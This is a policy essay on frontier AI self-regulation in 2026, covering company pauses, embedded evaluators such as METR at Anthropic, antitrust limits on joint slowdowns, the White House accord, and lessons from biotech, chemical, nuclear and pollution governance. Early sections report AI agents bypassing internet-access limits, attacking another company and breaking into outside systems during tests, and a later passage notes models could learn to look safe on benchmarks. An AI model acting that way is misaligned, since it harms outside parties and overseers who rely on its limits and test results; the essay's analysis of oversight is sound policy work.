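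In September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had bypassed limits on its internet access during training, while the Associated Press linked the pause to incidents earlier in the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards, but gave no date. Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

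Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that in November Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one prompted the decision. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued, and that the company would wait beyond January if its safeguards were still inadequate. Anthropic is also trying out its 14-day wait before using a model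 that advances the frontier to help improve later ones.

| Measure | What prompted it | Length | Known cost | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops training for deployment | Its agents had attacked another company | Two weeks | No figure | OpenAI, as far as is known |
| OpenAI stops most work on its top models | Agents had gone beyond their limits | No end date | No figure | OpenAI, as far as is known |
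| OpenAI shelves a new model | The model failed internal tests | Indefinite | Lost sales, amount unknown | Anyone could see that no release happened, but not why |
| Anthropic stops its riskier training | Its models had broken into outside systems | Several weeks | No figure | Anthropic, as far as is known |
| Anthropic delays its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | About half of a three-month lead | Probably its embedded evaluators |
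| Anthropic waits before using a new model for research | No incident | 14 days per model | Seven days, if the new model doubles the speed of research | Probably its embedded evaluators |

OpenAI's three measures and Anthropic's August pause came after something had gone wrong. By then a company needs little altruism to stop, because another incident could bring lawsuits, lost customers or a hostile law. Zvi similarly thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, and sometimes is forced to act in ways outsiders can't easily see. The November delay is better evidence for voluntary restraint, since Anthropic acted before any incident.

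It's hard to say how much the delay set Anthropic back. Six weeks would be about half a three-month lead, but Anthropic kept some research going, and OpenAI had been pausing too. Investors didn't seem worried, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report relayed by Michael Parekh's newsletter. The rise may have had little to do with the delay, because Amodei's essay also described how Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell.

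OpenAI's caution also led it to put off selling shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, Huamani and Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Altman conceded that safety cases and monitoring have "significant costs" but said they were worth it.

The slowdown also moved people into safety work. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic reassigned dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. One hundred people would equal about a sixth of the 600 or so who worked full-time on technical AI safety worldwide in 2025. Some of the reassigned staff will work on security rather than alignment research, and Anthropic can move them back at any time. Even so, they had been making models more capable, so this is a rare case where a decision to slow down clearly increased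 work on safety.

Outsiders mostly have to take the companies' word for all of this. They can see that a product hasn't been released, but a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out. Even press accounts of OpenAI's September pause disagreed about its cause. Someone independent has to be inside a company to confirm that it has stopped.

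### Amodei's September plan

Amodei's essay of 12 September started from that problem. He proposed that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, who would confirm that it was following its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps didn't have to happen strictly in that order, but evaluators would make any later promise to slow down easier to check.

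Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He had since come to think that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His view of 2023 supports the argument that early rules can slow AI development before a delay would help safety research much, though he was arguing that a delay would now help.

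He suggested that companies set standards together before legislators acted. "Unfortunately, passing laws can take time," he wrote, in a passage quoted by The Indian Express.

Altman agreed within hours and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article. Representative Ro Khanna, however, said the plan "doesn't go nearly far enough" and called for a pause on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties, The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reported. Representative Ted Lieu welcomed the evaluators but asked whether Amodei would certify that Anthropic could turn its models off. An evaluator who discovers that a company can't control its model can only report the problem.

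Huamani and Chan describe four possible international agreements in the plan, from most to least feasible. Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could also require tests before release, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, or slow all AI development. By the end of November, the United States had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline helps after an accident but doesn't limit what either country builds, so it does less than even a ban on a few dangerous uses, the most feasible of the four agreements.

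### What the evaluators can see

In 2024, it was still doubtful whether any outside group had the skills and access to audit a frontier developer. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from the nonprofit METR had begun work with employee-like access.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that the six-person METR team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can insist on redactions in a few defined categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six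 METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

METR is the only group with this much access. Anthropic plans a middle level, where evaluators see less but can still publish without approval, and a lower level for narrow investigations, where they need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lower level and is reviewing the claims about chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

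These terms came out of a negotiation. According to Reuters reporting cited by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though Anthropic had since become more flexible. METR had asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about the limits on its access. It had some bargaining power because few other groups could do the work. But a company that disliked METR's terms could have looked for a more accommodating evaluator. A law could remove that option by setting the same minimum terms for everyone.

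Zvi thinks the companies have fallen short of the access they promised, mainly because they have intellectual property to hide. If a company adopted a design that made its model's reasoning harder to monitor, an evaluator barred from seeing the model's architecture might see the effects without learning the cause. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that outside audits would remain "company-controlled" until companies made their commitments firm and public.

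Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. But The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says that Anthropic is paying Accenture, another of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. That average of $200 million a year is small compared with Accenture's total revenue of around $70 billion, but it could be very important to the part of the firm that does the evaluating.

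METR has already published at least one finding awkward for Anthropic, about how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. Outsiders could not learn as much from the 2023 commitments. OpenAI promised in September to admit evaluators, but much less is public about who they are and what they may see.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

A company can admit evaluators on its own, but limits on the rate of progress work only if rivals adopt them together, and American competition law makes such agreements risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without asking whether they did harm.

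Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that each would release only one new model a year. Customers would wait longer for better products, and neither company would have to worry about the other releasing one first. A court could see this as an agreement to limit output. The companies would risk fines, customers could sue for three times their losses, and executives could in principle go to prison.

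An agreement between competitors may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to compete on price because it thought low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

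Legal suspicion of agreements between competitors has a reasonable basis. In 1969 the US government accused the main American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. AI companies could likewise agree to delay measures that would help the public but cost them money, such as safeguards, and describe the agreement as responsible pacing.

Companies can still act without permission. Each can slow down independently, announce that it has done so and hope that others follow. They can also lobby together for a law that would slow them all. Sharing safety research or agreeing on common tests is usually less risky than limiting output, because courts weigh the benefits of such cooperation against the harm to competition. Altman was therefore largely right to say that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. His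 claim is harder to defend if he meant a joint limit on capability of the kind OpenAI proposed in November.

There are several ways to make such a limit lawful:

- Congress could exempt agreements about AI safety, perhaps on condition that officials attend the meetings and approve the terms.
- Congress or an agency could set the limit itself, so that the companies would be obeying a rule and would need no agreement.
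- The president could use a section of the Defense Production Act that protects companies from antitrust claims when they make agreements needed for national defence under government supervision. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies.
- The Justice Department could state that it had no intention of challenging a particular plan. This would be quick, but it wouldn't stop a state or a customer from suing.

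All four need the government's help. Developers may therefore have to wait for government to act before they can start on the measure that would do most to calm a race, which is the reverse of industry leading first. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to giving the leading companies a waiver. He wrote in his reply to Amodei that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules for such an important technology, according to Huamani and Chan. The American Conservative called the plan a cartel. This objection is strong if the companies choose the terms themselves. It is weaker if the government sets the terms and applies them only to the leaders, because limiting the leaders gives smaller competitors like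 Cohere time to catch up.

### The White House accord

The agreement that six companies signed on 29 September covered internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. It did not provide for a joint slowdown. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) described a voluntary commitment released by the White House and leading companies as a path towards self-regulation that was in many ways a positive step but left important questions open.

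The accord is narrower than the promises of 2023 and easier to check. Companies promised then to research risks to society, but nobody could say exactly when one had done enough, whereas on 1 January 2027 anyone can ask whether a company has hired an auditor. The minimum standards for internal controls, due by the end of that month, will be harder to judge because the companies are helping to write them.

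The accord has no penalties. The president's support also would not legalize an agreement to slow down. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up petrol prices with government officials' knowledge, because Congress had never authorized the scheme.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that mislead their customers, so a company that falsely claimed to have complied could face some legal trouble, though it could avoid this by openly withdrawing. Otherwise, signatories mainly risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. His displeasure may be a strong incentive to comply while he cares about the accord, but he also opposes binding limits, and companies can't tell how long his interest will last.

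### From voluntary practice to law

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei welcomed the White House accord but called for a law that would bind every company, arguing that a single company could endanger the public by going back on its commitments. Zvi quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

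A simple calculation supports him. If each of six companies has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a commitment for a year, and they decide independently, the chance that all six keep it is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. Over two years it falls to 28 per cent. But companies watch one another, so it may be more likely that they all keep the commitment or all abandon it. Anthropic changed its policy in February because others might not stop, and the same reasoning can lead one company after another to defect.

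In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) doubted that Amodei should have much say in the matter. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares. Karpf wanted public regulation to change those incentives. By November, Amodei's proposals had moved much closer to that position.

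Voluntary commitments can be useful even if Karpf is right, because they give legislators something to copy. Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, and other companies promised in Seoul to write their own. California and New York then made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the same laws require system cards, the reports on a new model's capabilities and risks that companies had previously published by choice.

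Embedded evaluators could follow the same route. METR and Anthropic have had to decide what evaluators may see, who can remove a passage from a report and whether the evaluator may complain about the removal. Legislators can copy those terms or correct any that fail. The 14-day wait should also show whether a company can tell safety research from work that improves the next model. Inspectors would have to make the same distinction under Amodei's proposed law.

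Voluntary commitments can also make a law seem less necessary. A government that dislikes regulation can cite the White House accord as evidence that companies are already dealing with the problem. The administration opposed binding rules before anyone signed the accord, so the accord probably didn't change its mind, but it may help the administration defend that position to Congress.

Another weakness is that legislators tend to copy what companies already find acceptable. California and New York wrote published frameworks and reports into law, but neither state can stop a dangerous model, and neither required companies to keep the pledge that Anthropic later dropped. A law could instead require all companies to adopt the strongest practices of each. Under SaferAI's scoring, a framework combining those practices would have reached 52 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the best company.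 The remaining 48 per cent would have to come from practices that no AI company had yet adopted.

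## What other hazardous technologies show

Most of the AI companies' detailed safety commitments date from 2023 or later, so their record is short. Biologists, chemical makers and nuclear operators started trying to govern themselves decades ago, and American power stations have faced national pollution rules since the early 1970s. These longer records can be used to test some of the assumptions in the dispute over AI.

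### Biologists pause their own research

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that an altered microbe might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In 1974 a small group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked researchers everywhere to suspend the experiments that seemed most dangerous. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these experiments involved animal tumour viruses or could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

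In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the pause. Lawyers and 16 journalists also attended. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the scientists concluded, though not unanimously, that research should go ahead under strict guidelines. In the summer of 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, issued guidelines based on their recommendations.

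The first half of this story supports the case for industry leadership. Scientists raised the alarm before the technique had harmed anyone, stopped work they wanted to do and drafted the first rules. But they didn't plan to run the system themselves, since the organizers had asked the NIH for guidelines before the conference met. Politicians were also considering harsher measures. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the Cambridge, Massachusetts, city council held a heated televised debate about banning the research, including at Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). Some members of Congress seemed ready to create a new regulatory agency.

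The guidelines were binding mainly because most of the funding was federal, and a researcher who ignored them risked losing it. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH's recombinant DNA committee, makes this point in his foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients without authorization. The penalties affected his existing NIH grants and his ability to get new ones for three years.

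This threat didn't work on companies that paid for their own research, though some, such as Genentech and Eli Lilly, submitted their plans to the committee voluntarily. Between 1986 and 1995, industry also overtook the federal government in spending on health research, rising from $6.2 billion to $18.6 billion while federal spending rose from $6.8 billion to $13.4 billion. Frontier AI developers don't depend on research grants either, so a government that wanted similar influence over them would have to control something else they need, such as advanced chips or permission to sell their models.

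The scientists of 1974 also had less to lose than an AI company does. Most were academics, who might miss a discovery by pausing for several months but would not lose billions of dollars in sales. Commercial interests did already exist, since Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique that November.

The episode gives some support to the claim that regulation distracts from research. Fredrickson estimated that he spent at least half his time on recombinant DNA from 1976 to 1978. He also thought the Asilomar rules made it harder to find out how dangerous the research was, because they restricted the experiments that could have settled the question. A long pause in AI training could have a similar effect if researchers need more capable models to study the dangers.

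Walters thinks, however, that the rules set the field back by two or three years at most, and that much of the problem was the lack of a clear procedure for revising them. A proposal to relax a rule could look like an attempt to break it. By 1979 even Maxine Singer, one of the organizers of Asilomar, was complaining that the guidelines weren't loosening fast enough. The NIH relaxed them rapidly in the early 1980s, after the feared dangers had not appeared. Their absence doesn't show that the caution was a mistake, because in 1975 nobody had a firm basis for estimating the risk.

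### Chemical companies promise to do better

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' opinion of the chemical industry was already falling, and the share with a favourable view dropped from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Polls suggested that most of the public didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so one company's mistakes hurt even the careful companies.

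The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. The codes required these practices but set no performance targets. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could choose by how much. Each year it graded its own progress and sent the association the results, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

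In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether this worked. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the government's Toxic Release Inventory, in which American factories have to report their emissions. Between 130 and 160 of the companies belonged to the programme in any given year.

King and Lenox weighted emissions by toxicity, since some chemicals are far more harmful per pound than others. They based the weights on the smallest spill of each chemical that a company must report to the government. That threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for relatively harmless ones such as isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the most toxic chemicals counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of its size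 in the same industry.

Members tended to be larger and better known than other companies, and they already polluted more than similar companies at the start. Their relative performance then improved more slowly than non-members' did. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period and progressed faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme began.

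The programme had no detectable benefit for its members' emissions, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that joining made companies worse. When King and Lenox used a method that controls for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though that method could detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at first, which would have made them look dirtier.

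King and Lenox think some companies may have used membership to hide poor performance, because it made good and bad performers harder to tell apart. On the other hand, the national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill cited research reporting that executives of leading chemical companies pressed laggards to follow the codes. However, that pressure could improve compliance without reducing pollution if the codes didn't limit pollution.

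California's SB 53 has a similar weakness, though the state can fine an AI developer for breaking its own safety framework. The White House accord has no penalties, so it is closer to Responsible Care, but it requires an external auditor, which the chemical programme lacked in the 1990s. By 2002 the chemical industry had added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later argued in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes tend to have both impartial checks and outside pressure, such as a threat of regulation.

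King and Lenox could carry out their test only because the law required every large plant to report its emissions, whether or not it had joined. No comparable public record exists for AI. Incident reports under the new state laws could start to provide one, if officials publish enough of them.

### Nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to obeying stricter government rules. By the end of the year, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since.

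The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. According to the commission, teams of about 20 people inspected each nuclear site every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on long loans from the industry, and the rest came from other power companies for that inspection alone. The process took five or six weeks, including two weeks at the site, where the team watched how staff worked and handled simulated emergencies.

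INPO then gave each site a grade from 1 to 5. At a private annual meeting, INPO's president read the grades to the chief executives of all the power companies.

| Grade | Share of sites | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40% | Congratulations at the conference dinner and lower insurance premiums |
| 2 | 40–50% | No special action |
| 3 or 4 | 10–15% | A chief executive with a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot |
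| 5 | None since the late 1980s | The plant shut down |

The companies insured their plants through a mutual insurer that they owned together, which used INPO's grades to set premiums. No company ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably have risked losing its cover.

INPO has no legal power over its members, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency, can fine them or close their plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the agency the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". From 1984, INPO's inspectors repeatedly found serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. When the company running the plant failed to satisfy them, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then convened an industry panel, which condemned the company's plan for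 restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

The industry's safety record did improve. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says that a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, while most plants had none by 2007. Workers' total radiation exposure had fallen to about a seventh of its earlier level. It's hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because every operator was a member, which left no non-members for comparison, and government rules and equipment changed over the same years.

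Self-policing can also lead a regulator to do less. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an audit for Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections at the time. But the agency had cut back one type of special inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work. It had also decided about 12 times in two years not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. That is few compared with the roughly 180 notices it did issue, but INPO's warnings were confidential, so the public didn't see them.

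INPO told the auditors that publishing its reports would make companies less candid. The same argument applies to embedded evaluators, whose colleagues may tell them less if anything they say could be published. The NRC solved this by having its own inspectors read the confidential reports at each plant. An AI regulator could have the same right, so that evaluators' private findings would still reach someone with the power to stop a model.

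An industry inspectorate and the regulator behind it can still fail together. In 2001, NRC inspectors were so worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio that they prepared an emergency order to close it. Senior officials held off, partly to avoid hurting the plant's finances, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. Workers later found a hole the size of a football in the steel of the reactor vessel. Greenpeace, which also criticizes INPO for its secrecy, cites the case as a failure by INPO, whose peer pressure hadn't prevented the problem.

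Even so, the Deepwater Horizon commission thought self-policing could usefully supplement regulation but not replace it. One example it gave of what can go wrong was a voluntary 2004 programme in which the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks. The agency's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it during the 2008 financial crisis.

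### Did pollution rules bring in research?

Sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations causes acid rain and damages people's lungs. A power station can remove much of it with a scrubber, which treats the exhaust gas with a substance such as limestone. A London power station was removing sulphur dioxide from its exhaust by 1926, but American companies had little reason to buy scrubbers before the government set national limits.

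Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, counted American patents for controlling sulphur dioxide over more than a century. Before 1970, inventors filed no more than four in any year, although the government had been funding research since the 1950s. In 1970 Congress required national air-quality standards, and filings never fell below 76 a year afterwards. The number of American companies selling scrubbers rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s.

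This is evidence against the idea that regulation generally crowds out research. Taylor and colleagues also compared the timing of patents with the timing of laws, including a serious but failed attempt to pass one in 1987. For patents filed after the mid-1970s, the laws accounted for 64 per cent of the year-to-year variation. In a broader set of patents going back further, the laws accounted for 39 per cent and public research spending for only 4 per cent.

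These percentages probably understate the value of public research. A test facility that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) funded in 1972 was crucial to the scrubbers now in use around the world. Binding rules also led the government to spend more on research. Power companies had argued in court that scrubbers weren't a proven technology, so the EPA rapidly expanded its research in the mid-1970s to show that they worked. The spending fell after 1975.

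Even the expectation of a law can encourage invention, though some of the work may go into technology that the final law doesn't require. Experts told Taylor and colleagues that the prospect of stricter rules in the 1980s caused a burst of patents in 1988. Some of that effort went into cheap scrubbers that the new rules seemed likely to require. But the law that Congress passed in 1990 let companies switch to low-sulphur coal instead, and the expected market for cheap scrubbers never appeared.

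The design of a rule also affects what people invent. From the late 1970s, most new coal plants had to install scrubbers, typically to remove 90 per cent of their sulphur dioxide, and gained nothing by removing more. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001) found that patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing pollution. Under the 1990 law, companies needed a permit for each ton they emitted and could sell any permits they didn't use. Patents from the 1990s cut costs and improved removal.

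Suppose a plant would emit 10,000 tons a year without a scrubber. Removing 95 per cent of that instead of 90 would eliminate another 500 tons. The company would have earned nothing for this under the old rule, but would now earn $100,000 a year if permits sold for $200 each.

An AI law that only requires a passing score could similarly encourage research into passing more cheaply. Rewarding companies for exceeding the minimum might help, but only if the score measures what the government cares about. A sensor in a chimney measures sulphur dioxide directly, but a safety benchmark measures a sign of safety, which a model could learn to imitate. Rewarding higher scores might therefore produce models that are better at looking safe.

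There are other reasons for caution. Patent counts show that more people worked on controlling sulphur dioxide, but not what they would otherwise have been doing. Engineers also knew roughly how to build a scrubber, while nobody knows how to make a much more capable AI reliably safe. The evidence from other industries is mixed. Taylor and colleagues cite one study that found no correlation between patents and spending on pollution control, and another that found patents followed spending by about two years.

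The clearest parallel is AI testing. A law requiring independent tests would create paying customers for evaluators, much as the air-quality rules did for scrubber makers. It would do less for research on problems that no test can yet detect.

### An ozone treaty without limits

Efforts to protect the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light, are a test of the early-institutions claim because countries agreed on a framework before they settled the details. In the early 1980s, governments tried and failed to agree on limits for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that scientists suspected of destroying ozone. In March 1985, they instead adopted the Vienna Convention, in which they set no limits on any chemical but promised to cooperate on research and agreed on how to add binding rules later.

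Two months later, British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The protocol let its members tighten the limits on listed chemicals without negotiating and ratifying a new treaty. By 1992 they had agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 1996.

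The Vienna Convention probably made the protocol easier to reach, because diplomats were already talking and had a procedure to follow. But the discovery of the ozone hole made ministers much more willing to act, and they might have negotiated a treaty quickly even without the convention. CFCs were also unusually easy to regulate, because a few large companies made most of them, substitutes were being developed, and the largest producer, DuPont, had publicly backed international limits by 1986.

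Negotiators could identify each CFC exactly and count the tons each country produced. An AI treaty would need a comparable unit, but computing power and perplexity both have serious faults as measures. Governments could still agree now on who would choose the measure, what countries would report and how members could change a limit. The hotline between the United States and China is a smaller first step than the Vienna Convention was for ozone.

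The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Haydn Belfield's plan to sell large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that accept inspections would work similarly.

### What is different about AI

Frontier AI is more like nuclear power than the chemical industry in the number of companies involved. Six companies signed the White House accord, compared with 26 power companies in INPO in 2010 and about 1,500 chemical companies in King and Lenox's study. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* lists nuclear power's small number of sites and owners among the reasons the oil industry might find INPO hard to copy. Having few companies gives frontier AI an advantage over the oil industry in copying INPO.

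But nuclear operators faced relatively little competition when they founded INPO, so they could lend one another engineers. An OpenAI employee who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic might bring back valuable secrets. AI inspectors therefore have to come from outside the industry, where fewer people understand frontier models. AI developers also don't have to satisfy a shared insurer. A government could make them buy insurance, but insurers would struggle to set a premium for a disaster that has never happened.

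AI also changes much faster than these technologies. The NIH took nearly a year and a half to issue its guidelines after Asilomar, and INPO visited each site every two years. A frontier company can release several models in either period. INPO needed almost a decade to prove, at Peach Bottom, that it could force out a company's leadership. The NRC's inspectors, who are based at the plants, are a better precedent for AI than INPO's visiting teams, and embedded evaluators are already based on site in the same way.

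Military value makes the comparison less encouraging. Sulphur dioxide and CFCs offered no military advantage, but genetic engineering did. After signing the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, the Soviet Union ran a secret programme that used the new techniques to develop such weapons. The NIH's control over American grants couldn't affect that work. Governments that see AI as a military advantage may likewise restrain companies while exempting their own projects, or suspect their rivals of doing so.

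Some harm from AI may be irreversible, and this is the hardest difference to deal with. INPO followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Responsible Care followed Bhopal, and American air-pollution laws followed lethal smogs. In each case, people had a chance to learn from the disaster. They may get the same chance with AI, since an incident such as the July attack on Hugging Face can frighten an industry without destroying it, as Three Mile Island did. But if the first serious failure is a permanent loss of control, people will not be able to respond by creating an inspectorate or passing laws.

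Recombinant DNA and the ozone layer are the more useful precedents for that danger, because people acted before they were sure of the risk. Their rules turned out to be too strict for DNA research and too lenient for CFCs. The Montreal Protocol on CFCs included a procedure for correcting the error, while the first NIH guidelines on DNA research did not.
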